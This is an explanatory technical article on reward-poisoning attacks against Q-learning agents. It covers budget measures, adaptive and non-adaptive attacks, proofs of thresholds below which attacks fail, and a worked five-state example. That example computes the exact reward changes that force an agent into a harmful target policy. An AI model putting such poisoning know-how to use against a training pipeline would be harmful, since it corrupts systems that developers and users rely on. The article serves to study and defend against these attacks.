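# Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning: Budget Thresholds, Adaptive Attacks and Non-Adaptive Attacks

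## How reward poisoning works and how its budget is counted

Reward poisoning is an attack on a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The attacker changes the rewards that the program receives during training, but not the program itself or its environment. Well-chosen changes make the program settle on behaviour that the attacker picked, even though its learning algorithm works as designed.

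Reward poisoning is a risk wherever rewards come from people or systems the developer doesn't control. Recommendation systems, for example, often use clicks, purchases or viewing time as rewards. *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control* (Ma, 2021) describes how a group of users could give a film very low ratings until the system stops recommending it. An insider could get the same result by editing honest users' feedback.

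Rewards are one of several channels an attacker can use. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) also covers attacks that falsify the learner's observation of its state and attacks on the commands that carry out its actions. Poisoning also differs from attacks that disturb a trained policy's inputs without changing what it has learned.

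### The learner

At each step, a reinforcement learner (or agent) is in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Later rewards are discounted by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 today.

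The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally ever after. An agent that knew all the true Q-values would simply take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, the algorithm at the centre of the theory, keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after every step:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × the highest entry for the next state)

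Here s is the state, a the action and r the reward, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The entry for a state and action changes only when the agent takes that action in that state, so the agent has to explore. Under ε-greedy exploration, it takes the action with the highest entry with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, set ε to 0.1 in their experiments. With two actions, such an agent takes the one with the lower entry on about one step in twenty.

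### A chain of five states

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their theory on five states in a row. The right-most state is the goal, where the episode ends. In each of the four ordinary states the agent can move left or right, and a left move at the far end runs it into a wall and leaves it where it was. Every move costs 0.1 and reaching the goal adds 1, so the final move pays 0.9. (The paper's wording would also allow a final payment of a full 1, but only 0.9 reproduces the thresholds that it prints.)

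With a discount factor of 0.9, we can calculate the value of each state by working backwards from the goal. The state next to the goal has a value of 0.9. One state further left, the agent receives a reward of −0.1 plus the discounted value of the next state, which gives −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71. The next state to the left has a value of −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.539, and the leftmost state has a value of −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.539 = 0.3851. The same arithmetic gives the Q-values for left moves.

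| State | Q-value of moving right | Q-value of moving left | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the goal | 0.9 | 0.539 | 0.361 |
| Two moves away | 0.71 | 0.3851 | 0.3249 |
| Three moves away | 0.539 | 0.2466 | 0.2924 |
| Far end, by the wall | 0.3851 | 0.2466 | 0.1385 |

The value gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and another action there. It is smallest at the far end, where moving left bumps the agent into the wall and wastes one move. A left move anywhere else wastes two because the agent must also walk back.

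Without interference, the best policy is to move right everywhere. The attacker wants the agent to move right in the first three states of the table but to keep walking into the wall once it reaches the far end. The entry of 0.2466 understates the harm because it is calculated for an agent that hits the wall once and then heads for the goal. An agent that hits the wall forever receives a reward of −0.1 on every step, for a total discounted reward of −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1.

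### Where the attacker stands and what counts as success

The attacker sits between the environment and the agent. The agent acts, and the environment produces a next state and a reward r. The attacker adds a number δ, positive or negative, to r, and the agent performs its usual update with r + δ in place of r.

Suppose the agent on the chain starts with a table of zeros and uses the learning rate of 0.9 from Zhang and colleagues. At the far end, it moves right and earns −0.1, which would set the entry for that move to 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09. If the attacker subtracts a further 0.2 from the reward, the entry becomes −0.27. On its next visit, the agent moves left into the wall, the attacker adds 0.2, and the entry for moving left becomes 0.09. After these two altered rewards, moving left has the higher entry, whereas unaltered rewards would have left both at −0.09. This may not last, because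 later updates bring in the value of the goal as the agent learns about the states in between.

The attacker's goal is a target policy, which lists the actions the attacker would accept in each state. If every action is acceptable in a state, the attacker does not care what the agent does there. Zhang and colleagues call the remaining states "target states". In a hundred-cell grid, for example, an attacker might care about only three cells. The agent's table meets the target when, in every target state, the highest entry for an acceptable action is strictly greater than the highest entry for an unacceptable one.

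The rounds off target are the expected number of training steps at which the table fails to meet the target. An attack is feasible if that number is finite even when training never ends. An attack that needs 9,000 steps to make the table meet the target permanently is therefore feasible, while one that lets the table miss the target once in every hundred steps, forever, is infeasible even though the table meets the target 99 percent of the time. The count depends only on the table and not on the action taken, so a random exploratory step to the right doesn't add to it if the table already meets the target.

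Zhang and colleagues use "attack cost" to mean the number of rounds the learner spends off target. Several other papers use the phrase for the amount by which the attacker changes rewards. An attack with a small cost in one sense may have a large cost in the other.

Some attackers have no target policy. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) studies an attacker who only wants the best policy the agent learns to perform as badly as possible. In one respect this is easier than forcing a specific policy, since any bad policy will do.

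### Ways of counting a budget

An attacker with no limits could choose any rewards, so every theorem and experiment assumes some budget. Ma gives two practical reasons for a budget, both related to detection, and they lead to different limits. A very large change to one reward stands out to anyone who screens the data for outliers, and frequent interference can raise an alarm even when each change is small.

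The per-step cap, Δ, is the largest change the attacker may make to any single reward. It does not limit how often the attacker acts. If Δ = 0.2, the attacker can change the −0.1 reward for an ordinary move on the chain to anything from −0.3 to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues count budgets this way, and their thresholds, below which every attack fails and above which particular attacks succeed, are values of Δ.

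Total perturbation, written C, is the sum of the absolute sizes of all reward changes during training. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on C and calls an environment attackable if the attacker can force the target policy in nearly all episodes while C grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If C grows with the square root of training time, for instance, a run a hundred times longer requires only ten times as much total perturbation. To stay within such a budget, the attacker has to leave rewards unchanged whenever the learner already does what the attacker wants. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that a successful attack makes the learner follow the target policy most of the time, so any change to the rewards for target actions would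 recur for as long as training lasts.

The two notions of success differ because a rule that keeps altering rewards at every step can be feasible, with only finitely many rounds off target, even though the total change to the rewards grows without limit.

A third quantity is the number of rewards the attacker changes. Dividing this number by the length of training gives the share of rewards that are poisoned. Rangi and colleagues report the number alongside the total amount of change. Xu and colleagues limit the number of altered steps and the largest single change, and in their experiments they also consider the total change within an episode. They write the number of altered steps as C, which is easy to confuse with total perturbation. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović give the attacker a fixed probability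 of replacing the reward at each step. They also add what they call a soft budget, which allows the attacker to shift rewards too far but penalizes this in the attacker's objective.

The share of training data that an attack poisons depends on the unit counted, such as steps or episodes. An attacker who alters one reward in every 200-step episode has poisoned 0.5% of the steps and all of the episodes.

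An attack can be small on one of these scales and large on another, so a small value on one does not show that the attack is weak. Consider a training run of 100,000 steps. An attacker who changes every reward by a cap of 0.2 poisons the whole run, with a total perturbation of 20,000. A second attacker reaches the same total by changing one reward in a hundred by 20, which poisons only 1 percent of the steps but exceeds the first attacker's cap a hundredfold. A third changes thirty rewards by 1 each, which also exceeds the 0.2 cap, but the total is only 30. The only general relation among the scales is that total perturbation cannot exceed the cap times the number of altered steps.

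The difference shows up in practice when an attacker faces both a cap on each change and a fixed total. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests attacks under both limits. A greedy attack that alters the reward at every step performs poorly because it uses up the total early, and the agent then trains on unaltered rewards. The paper's own method also uses the full cap whenever it acts, but it can still make the agent mostly choose target actions when the total is slightly less than the method needs.

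An attacker may also be limited in which rewards it can change and what values it can give them. Huang, Huang and Zhu describe attackers who can change rewards only in certain states. Such attackers can still influence what the agent learns to do in other states, because the value of one state affects the values of its neighbours. Their survey cites work in which poisoning a single state changed the learned action in many.

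A range limit requires the altered reward to stay within the normal span of rewards. In the bounded setting of Rangi and colleagues, both true and altered rewards lie between 0 and 1. An attacker can therefore lower a true reward of 0.9 by up to 0.9 but raise it by only 0.1. The possible change depends on the true reward, whereas a cap allows the same change everywhere. Rangi and colleagues also bar the attacker from changing the reward for a target action, to keep the total down.

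Together, these two rules would protect the chain completely, however high the per-step cap. The chain's rewards run from −0.1 to 0.9. At the far end, the attacker cannot raise the reward for hitting the wall, because that is the target action, and cannot lower the reward for moving right, because it is already the lowest in the range. The only remaining changes are bonuses for moving left in the other three states, and these make leaving the far end more attractive.

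### What the attacker's rule may read

An attack is a rule for choosing δ from what the attacker observes, and two attackers with the same budget can observe different things. Zhang and colleagues call an attack non-adaptive if the rule uses only the current state, the action and the next state. On the chain, such a rule might subtract 0.2 from the reward whenever the agent moves right from the far end and add 0.2 whenever it hits the wall, whether at step 10 or step 90,000. An adaptive attack also uses what the agent has learned so far, which for Q-learning is the Q-table. It could change the reward only when the table ranks "right" above "left" at the far end, and by just enough to reverse that order.

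Adaptive attacks can be simple. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling radio networks, the attacker waits until the agent's estimated Q-value passes a threshold and then flips the sign of the reward or shrinks it, so the agent receives the worst feedback when it is doing well.

Under a non-adaptive attack, the agent faces a changed but fixed reward function, so the ordinary theory of learning still applies and the agent finds the best policy for the wrong rewards. Xu and colleagues use this by having their attacker invent an environment with different rewards and feed those rewards to the agent, on the assumption that an efficient learner will do well in any fixed environment. Under an adaptive attack, the same action in the same state can earn different rewards on different visits, depending on the agent's Q-table, so the standard proof that Q-learning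 converges no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues prove that adaptive attacks are faster when the targets are confined to a few states and the cap is large enough.

Whether an attacker can read the agent's Q-table during training is separate from whether it knows the environment beforehand. Zhang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the environment and the learning algorithm and lacks only advance knowledge of random events. Even their non-adaptive attack needs much of this knowledge, because the attacker computes its fixed rule from the true Q-values. Xu and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, who knows neither the algorithm nor how the environment behaves and sees only the current state, action and reward. Rangi and colleagues allow the reward change to depend on the entire history of the run. An attacker who also knows the learning algorithm and its starting values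 can reconstruct the Q-table from that history, so a rule that used the history could be adaptive without reading the table directly.

The word "adaptive" has other uses in this literature. Sasnauskas and colleagues apply it to any attacker who reads the agent's past interactions. Their victim is a transformer that learns from a running record of its experience while its parameters stay fixed, so reading that record is close to reading what the agent has learned. But they introduce this stronger attacker so that it can adapt to the victim's defences. In security research more broadly, an adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. Ma uses the word for an attack that needs a smaller budget when the problem is easy.

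The defence-aware sense of "adaptive" is the one most easily confused with Zhang and colleagues' definition, but an attack can meet either one without meeting the other. Suppose the agent's developer discards every reward outside the normal range. An attacker who knows this and writes a fixed rule that stays inside the range has adapted to the defence, but the attack is non-adaptive under Zhang and colleagues' definition. An attacker who follows the agent's table step by step without knowing about the filter runs an adaptive attack under that definition, and the developer may discard most of the poisoned rewards.

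## Proofs that small changes to rewards must fail

Some reward-poisoning attacks change rewards too little to succeed, no matter how the attacker chooses each change. Zhang and colleagues prove this for Q-learning by bounding how far an attacker can shift the learner's Q-table when the change to each step's reward is capped. If the cap is small enough, the attacker cannot permanently change which action has the highest Q-value.

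### The boundedness theorem

Let Q* stand for the true Q-values, the ones an undisturbed learner would eventually reach. Suppose the attacker never changes a reward by more than Δ. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues is that, with probability 1, there comes a step after which every entry of the table stays within this band:

Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

The result assumes that the agent keeps visiting every state and action and that its learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. The cap is the only restriction on the attacker, so the result covers both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks, including attacks on every step.

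The band extends Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ) in each direction, because an attacker can change the reward by up to the cap Δ at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this is ten times the cap, so a cap of 0.005 can move an entry by at most 0.05 in the long run. A cap of 0.2 gives a band of 2 either way, which is wider than the spread of values on the five-state chain and so rules nothing out.

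Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had already proved the same bound for non-adaptive attacks that depend only on the state and action. Under these attacks, Q-learning converges to a final table. Let D be the largest difference between any entry of that table and its true value. Each entry is a reward, which is off by at most Δ, plus γ times the value of the next state, which is off by at most D. So D ≤ Δ + γD, and therefore D ≤ Δ/(1 − γ).

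This argument fails for an adaptive attack because the table may never settle, which would leave no final table to compare with the true one.

### Two imaginary learners

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the attacked learner with two imaginary ones. All three start with the same table, use the same learning rates and go through the same sequence of states and actions. The attacked learner chooses the actions, and the other two only update their tables. The upper learner always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the lower learner always receives the true reward minus Δ.

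The proof shows by induction that the attacked learner's entries never rise above the upper learner's. The tables are equal at the start. Suppose that, at some later step, every entry in the upper learner's table is at least as high as the matching entry in the attacked learner's table. The next update changes the same entry in both:

attacked: (1 − α) × old entry + α × (r + δ + γ × highest entry for the next state)

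upper: (1 − α) × old entry + α × (r + Δ + γ × highest entry for the next state)

By assumption, each of the upper learner's old entries is at least as high as the attacked learner's corresponding entry. The upper learner's highest entry for the next state is therefore at least as high too. Δ is at least as large as δ because of the cap. If α is at most 1, the update gives none of these quantities a negative weight, so the upper learner's new entry is also at least as high. The same reasoning keeps the attacked learner's entries at or above the lower learner's.

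The two altered rewards in the earlier chain example illustrate this. The attacker's cap was 0.2 and the learning rate was 0.9.

| Entry at the far end | Lower learner | Attacked learner | Upper learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right", after one right move with δ = −0.2 | −0.27 | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| "Left", after one wall hit with δ = +0.2 | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0.163 |

When the attacker subtracts the full cap, the attacked learner's entry equals the lower learner's. When the attacker then adds the full cap, the entry is still lower than the upper learner's, because the upper learner has also stored a higher value for the move to the right.

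The induction does not depend on how the attacker chose δ, so it works for adaptive attacks. The rest of the proof concerns only the imaginary learners. Their rewards are shifted by a constant, so the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning applies to them. In a task that never ends, a constant bonus of Δ on every step raises all the true Q-values by Δ/(1 − γ), and a constant penalty lowers them by the same amount. The two imaginary tables therefore converge to the edges of the band, with the attacked table between them.

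An imaginary learner may approach its limit from outside the band, so the argument establishes the band only up to a margin that shrinks to zero. This margin does not affect the thresholds below because they apply to caps strictly smaller than the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the bounds are tight, since an attacker who always adds Δ drives the table to the upper bound. But in a task that never ends, this attack raises every entry equally, so it doesn't change the ranking of actions. Changing the ranking requires raising one action's entry relative to another's, and the tightness of the bounds does not show that an attacker can push one entry to the upper bound and the other to the lower bound at the same time.

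### Two thresholds

The two infeasibility thresholds follow from assuming that the attacker can do exactly that. If the best action's entry falls by Δ/(1 − γ) and another action's entry rises by the same amount, the gap between them shrinks by 2Δ/(1 − γ). The order is safe if this is less than the value gap, which means that

Δ < (1 − γ)/2 × value gap

Applying this to the smallest value gap in the environment gives the first threshold:

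Δ1 = (1 − γ)/2 × smallest value gap in any state

If the reward changes stay below Δ1, the best action eventually has the highest entry in every state, so the learner ends up with the correct policy. A defender can calculate Δ1 without knowing what the attacker wants.

The second threshold depends on the target policy. In each state, take the difference in value between the best action and the best of the actions that the attacker would accept. This is zero wherever the attacker accepts the best action. Then

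Δ2 = (1 − γ)/2 × largest such difference in any state

When the limit on reward changes is below Δ2, the learner eventually ranks the best action above every action the attacker would accept in at least one state. From then on, the learner's table never meets the target, so the number of rounds off target is infinite and the attack is infeasible.

The guarantee below Δ2 is weaker because it only ensures that the attacker cannot achieve the complete target. If the cap lies between Δ1 and Δ2, the attacker may still be able to corrupt the learner's choices in states with smaller gaps, and the learner may never settle on any policy. The guarantee may therefore be of little use to a defender who cares about one particular state, such as a dangerous one.

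For a target policy that specifies one action in every state, Huang and Zhu's bound gives the same number. They define a "robust region" around the true costs, and falsified costs inside it can never produce the target policy. The region's radius is (1 − γ) times the distance from the true Q-values to the nearest Q-table that yields the target, where γ is the discount factor. If distance is measured as the largest change to any entry, the smallest change that reverses the order of two entries moves each by half the gap between them, so the radius is (1 − γ)/2 times the largest gap, which is Δ2. The 2020 theorem extends this lower bound from fixed falsification to attackers who respond to what the learner has learned.

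### The thresholds on the chain

With a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier (1 − γ)/2 is 0.05, so each threshold is one twentieth of a value gap. The smallest gap on the chain is 0.1385, at the far end, which gives Δ1 = 0.0069. Zhang and colleagues' target policy differs from the best policy only in that state, so the largest gap the attacker must overturn is also 0.1385, and Δ2 is also 0.0069.

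Other targets would separate them. The table shows Δ2 for an attacker who wants the agent to move left in one state and right everywhere else.

| Where the attacker wants "left" | Value gap to overturn | Δ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the goal | 0.361 | 0.018 |
| Two moves away | 0.3249 | 0.016 |
| Three moves away | 0.2924 | 0.015 |
| Far end, by the wall | 0.1385 | 0.0069 |

For an attacker who wants "left" in all four states, Δ2 is 0.018, because it depends only on the largest gap. With a cap of 0.01, this attacker cannot achieve the full target. But 0.01 is above Δ1, so the theorem no longer guarantees the correct action at the far end.

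With a cap of 0.0069, the attacker can only change the penalty for an ordinary move from 0.1 to between about 0.093 and 0.107. The thresholds also shrink quickly for more far-sighted learners. If we raise the discount factor on the chain to 0.99, the gap at the far end falls to 0.106 and the multiplier falls to 0.005, so Δ1 drops to about 0.0005.

These numbers understate how safe the chain is. The band of Δ/(1 − γ) assumes that altered rewards continue forever, but an agent that moves right from the far end reaches the goal in four moves, which ends the episode. Shifting those four rewards by Δ changes the entry for "right" by at most 3.44Δ, and shifting the rewards for one wall hit followed by the walk to the goal changes the entry for "left" by at most 4.10Δ. To close a gap of 0.1385, the attacker needs 3.44Δ + 4.10Δ to be at least that large, which requires a cap of at least about 0.0184.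 Even this cap is too low for a lasting attack, which must keep the value of "left" above that of "right" for an agent that hits the wall forever, behavior with a true value of only −1.

The thresholds are therefore lower bounds on the cap an attacker needs, and a cap above them may still be too small. For the chain, Zhang and colleagues prove that an attack succeeds only once the cap reaches Δ3 = 0.132, nineteen times the threshold. Their theorems do not settle whether an attack can succeed with a cap between these two values.

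### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem requires the agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often. If the agent stops trying an action in some state, the table entry for that pair keeps its last value, even if that value is wrong. An adaptive attacker has some control over where the agent goes and could try to cause this. Constant ε-greedy exploration prevents it as long as random moves can reach every state, because the agent keeps trying every action regardless of how the attacker has changed its table. An agent that never explores lacks this protection. If it starts next to the goal and always moves right, it learns nothing about the far end, even without an attacker.

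The learning rates must add up to infinity over training, while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/t at step t meets both conditions. The first allows the learner to recover from any starting table, and the second makes random fluctuations average out. Zhang and colleagues' simulations use a constant rate of 0.9, which violates the second condition. The imaginary learners still converge on the chain, because its moves and true rewards are not random. With random rewards or transitions, a constant rate would leave all three tables fluctuating. The attacked table would still lie between the other two, but those two would no longer settle at the edges of the band.

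The proofs also depend on the cap on each change. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) proves that an attacker who can alter a small share of rewards by any amount can cause arbitrarily large errors in ordinary Q-learning. Q-learning with shrinking learning rates responds to average rewards, so rare but very large changes can move a Q-table entry as far as small constant ones. If the cap is below the threshold, the attack fails however large the total perturbation grows.

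The proof also assumes that the learner stores its Q-values in a table, where each update changes one entry. When a neural network estimates the Q-values, a single update can change the estimates for many states, so the step-by-step comparison with the imaginary learners no longer holds.

For a practitioner, the most serious limitation is that the guarantee only holds eventually. The theorem gives no number of steps after which the table stays inside the band, and before then even a weak attacker can change which action the learner prefers. This happens in the chain with a table of zeros, a learning rate of 0.9 and a cap of 0.006, which is below both thresholds. The agent moves right from the far end, the attacker subtracts 0.006, and the entry for that move becomes −0.0954. The agent then hits the wall, the attacker adds 0.006, and the entry for hitting the wall becomes −0.0846, so the learner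 now prefers the wall. The next wall hit lowers that entry to about −0.16 and reverses the order, but the theorem does not limit how long or how often such reversals can occur early in training.

The wait can also be long for reasons unrelated to the attacker. Suppose that every episode starts next to the goal and that the agent has already learned to move right, with ε at 0.1. It needs about 8,000 steps on average to reach the far end, because its random moves to the left must outnumber its moves to the right by three within one episode. If training stops before then, the entries for the far end may be little better than their starting values.

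More recent proofs for Q-learning also give rates. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, contrast the classical proofs, which show only that the table eventually converges, with newer ones in which the error after T steps is of order 1/√T. At that rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many steps. Since the imaginary learners are ordinary Q-learners with shifted rewards, a similar bound for them would also give a time by which the attacked learner enters the band. However, that bound would have to allow for actions that depend on the attacked table. The analysis in the 2025 paper assumes that a fixed policy collects the data, which rules out an attacker who influences where the agent goes.

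### Designing rewards with large gaps

Both thresholds grow in proportion to the value gaps, so Zhang and colleagues advise developers to design rewards that make the best actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This advice assumes that robustness depends on the environment as well as the learning algorithm. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues take the same view in their work on total perturbation, and note that most research on reward poisoning focuses on when attacks succeed rather than when they must fail.

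The simplest way to widen the gaps is to multiply every reward by ten. All Q-values and gaps grow tenfold, and Δ1 on the chain rises from 0.0069 to 0.069. This helps only if the gaps grow relative to the attacker's cap. If the attacker can only add a fixed amount to the reward that reaches the learner, the attack becomes ten times weaker relative to the gaps. But if the attacker submits false film ratings and the developer multiplies all ratings by ten, the false ratings grow by the same factor and the scaling doesn't help.

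A developer can also change the pattern of rewards while keeping them within a fixed range. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) do this to speed up learning, without an attacker in mind. They use linear programming to choose rewards between −1 and 1 that maximize the smallest value gap while keeping the intended policy optimal. They compare three reward schemes on a chain of 60 states with a discount factor of 0.95. The last column applies the formula for Δ1 to their gaps.

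| Reward scheme | Smallest value gap | Δ1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0.0024 | 0.00006 |
| −1 for every step | 0.0485 | 0.0012 |
| Both combined | 0.0509 | 0.0013 |

The gaps reflect how much value an agent at the start of the chain loses by wasting one move. The goal is 59 moves away, so a goal reward of 1 is worth only 0.95^59 = 0.0485 at the start. Wasting a move delays that reward by one step and loses 5% of its value, or 0.0024. When every step carries a penalty of 1 instead, a wasted move adds one more penalty at the end of the walk, which lowers the value at the start by 0.0485. The step penalty therefore raises the threshold about twentyfold, but only to around a thousandth of the largest reward allowed. Long tasks with heavy discounting have small gaps under any of these schemes.

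The method of Sowerby and colleagues is meant to teach a behaviour that the designer can already specify, and it also requires knowing how the environment responds to each action. But developers often use reinforcement learning because they don't know the best action in each state, in which case they can't check the gaps in advance. Changing rewards without this knowledge is risky. Of roughly ten million random reward functions that Sowerby and colleagues tried on a small grid, only about 5,000 made the intended policy optimal.

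Some environments also contain near-ties that a designer has no reason to remove. If two routes to a goal are almost equally good, the smallest gap is close to zero, and so is Δ1. An attacker may then be able to make the learner switch routes, but the learner loses very little by switching. The boundedness theorem also applies here. Once the table is inside the band, any action with the highest entry has a true Q-value at most 2Δ/(1 − γ) below that of the best action. The loss can accumulate if the agent makes such a choice at every step, as it does when it keeps hitting the wall, but the total loss is still small if the cap is small.

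The theorem cannot certify an environment against an attacker who can report any value in the normal reward range, however well the developer chooses the rewards. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, Q-values lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so no value gap can exceed 2/(1 − γ). The formula then gives a Δ1 of at most 1, or half the width of the reward range. The attacker can exceed this by replacing the highest reward with the lowest, which is a change of 2.

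## Fixed attack rules that provably succeed

If the per-step cap is large enough, an attacker can force a target policy without looking at the learner's Q-table. Zhang and colleagues prove this by constructing a non-adaptive rule that does so. Under such a rule, Q-learning finds the best policy for the altered rewards, so the attacker only needs to make the target policy the best one without changing any reward by more than the cap.

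### Working backwards from a Q-table

It is hard to find such rewards by trial and error, because changing one reward shifts the values of many states. It is easier to choose the Q-table that the learner should end up with and then calculate the rewards that produce it. In a correct table, each entry equals the expected reward plus γ times the highest entry for the next state. Rearranging this gives

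reward(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected highest entry for the next state

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) prove in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* that every Q-table corresponds to exactly one reward function in this way, so an attacker who can change rewards by any amount can force any target policy. Their proof uses a table with a small positive number e for every target action and 0 for every other action. The next state is then always worth e, so the rewards that produce the table are (1 − γ)e for target actions and −γe for the rest.

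That table doesn't depend on the true rewards, so using it can require large changes. On the five-state chain, with e = 0.1, it would cut the reward for the final move from 0.9 to 0.1. An attacker whose changes are capped does better by starting from the true table and shifting its entries.

Even large changes to rewards can leave the policy unchanged. In reward shaping, a designer gives each state s a number φ(s) and adds γφ(next state) − φ(s) to every reward. This lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, φ(s), so the ranking of actions stays the same however large the numbers are. Ma and colleagues compare shaping with their attack in a small example, and only the attack changes the learned policy.

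### How far each entry can move

In each target state, Zhang and colleagues raise the entries for acceptable actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower the others by the same amount. Entries for other states keep their true values. The attacker then calculates the rewards that produce this table, and the fixed change for each move is the difference between the calculated reward and the true one.

The divisor 1 + γ keeps every change within the cap. By the formula above, the change to a reward is

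change to the entry − γ × change to the value of the next state

Each entry moves by at most Δ/(1 + γ), so the next state's value, which is its highest entry, also moves by at most that much. In the worst case, the entry and the next state's value move in opposite directions, and the reward changes by Δ/(1 + γ) + γΔ/(1 + γ) = Δ. If the attacker shifted entries by the full Δ, some rewards might have to change by (1 + γ)Δ.

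The shift must also reverse the order of the actions. Raising one entry and lowering another by Δ/(1 + γ) closes a gap of 2Δ/(1 + γ), which is enough if Δ is greater than (1 + γ)/2 times the gap. This must hold in every target state, so the threshold is

Δ3 = (1 + γ)/2 × largest gap to overturn in any target state

The gap to overturn is the same one that enters Δ2.

For an attack to be feasible, the expected number of rounds off target must be finite, and convergence to the right table does not guarantee this by itself. If the cap is above Δ3, the chosen table meets the target with a margin, so all sufficiently similar tables meet it too. Zhang and colleagues combine this with a 2003 result by Even-Dar and Mansour on how fast Q-learning converges. The chance that the learner's table is still too far away at step T shrinks roughly like exp(−√T / L^2.5), where L bounds the number of steps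 the agent takes to try every action in every state. The sum of these chances over all steps is finite and of order L^5, although L can grow exponentially with the number of states.

This part of the proof uses learning rates of the form 1/(1 + t)^ω, with ω a little above one half, but the theorem is stated for a wider class.

### The rule on the chain

The gap to overturn at the far end of the chain is 0.1385 and γ is 0.9, so Δ3 = 0.95 × 0.1385 = 0.132. Suppose the cap is 0.2 and the attacker cares only about the far end. The shift is 0.2/1.9 = 0.105. It raises the entry for hitting the wall from 0.2466 to 0.3519 and lowers the entry for moving right from 0.3851 to 0.2798. Three rewards have to change:

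- **Hitting the wall.** The agent stays at the far end, which is now worth 0.3519, so the reward must be 0.3519 − 0.9 × 0.3519 = 0.035. The true reward is −0.1, so the attacker adds 0.135.
- **Leaving the far end.** The next state is still worth 0.539, so the reward must be 0.2798 − 0.9 × 0.539 = −0.205. The attacker subtracts 0.105.
- **Stepping left into the far end.** The far end's value has fallen from 0.3851 to 0.3519, which would lower the entry for this move. The attacker adds 0.030 to keep the entry at its true value.

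The third change is a by-product of the method. Without it, moving left towards the far end would look only slightly worse, which would not harm the attacker.

Under these rewards, hitting the wall appears to earn the agent 0.035 each time and 0.352 over a lifetime of doing so, but the agent actually loses 0.1 each time.

Under the full target policy, which also requires right moves in the other three states, the rule changes every reward.

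| Move | True reward | Change if only the far end matters | Change for the full target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far end: hit the wall | −0.1 | +0.135 | +0.135 |
| Far end: right | −0.1 | −0.105 | −0.200 |
| Three moves away: left | −0.1 | +0.030 | −0.075 |
| Three moves away: right | −0.1 | 0 | +0.011 |
| Two moves away: left | −0.1 | 0 | −0.200 |
| Two moves away: right | −0.1 | 0 | +0.011 |
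| Next to the goal: left | −0.1 | 0 | −0.200 |
| Next to the goal: right | 0.9 | 0 | +0.105 |

Δ3 is the same in both cases because the attacker has nothing to overturn in states where moving right is already best. But three changes in the last column are as large as the cap allows. Each applies to a move that is unacceptable to the attacker and leads to a state whose value has gone up, which is the worst case in the argument above.

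### Between the two thresholds

Δ2, the cap below which every attack on the target policy fails, differs from Δ3 only in its multiplier, so

Δ3 / Δ2 = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

This ratio is 3 for a discount factor of 0.5, 19 for 0.9 and 199 for 0.99, so the range of caps that neither proof covers widens quickly as the discount factor approaches 1.

If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts and both thresholds equal half the gap. The thresholds separate as γ grows because the impossibility proof assumes that every later change can help the attacker, while the construction allows for a change in the next state's value that may work against the attacker.

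The structure of the environment determines which assumption is closer to the truth. Suppose two actions lead to separate rooms that the agent never leaves. The attacker can lower every reward on the first path and raise every reward on the second, which moves the two entries in opposite directions by Δ/(1 − γ) each, the largest shift the impossibility proof allows for. In this environment, any cap above Δ2 is enough for the attack to succeed, so nobody can prove a higher safe cap from the value gap and discount factor alone.

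The small example of Ma and colleagues has two states. In each, the agent gets a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving to the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9, so the gap is 1, Δ2 is 0.05 and Δ3 is 0.95. An attacker who wants the agent to move every time must make the reward per step higher for moving than for staying. This requires Δ > 1 − Δ, so a fixed rule needs a cap above 0.5, which is halfway between Δ2 and Δ3.

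### The smallest cap for a fixed rule

Huang and Zhu give an exact test for whether a fixed rule produces a given target policy. They assume one target action in every state and write their result in terms of costs, but it carries over to rewards. First, calculate the value V of each state for an agent that follows the target policy forever and receives the altered rewards. Then check, for every state and every other action, that

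altered reward(s, a) + γ × expected V of the next state < V(s)

The left side is the value of deviating from the target policy once and then following it again. If no single deviation increases the value, no series of deviations does either. Q-learning therefore converges to the target policy if and only if all these inequalities hold.

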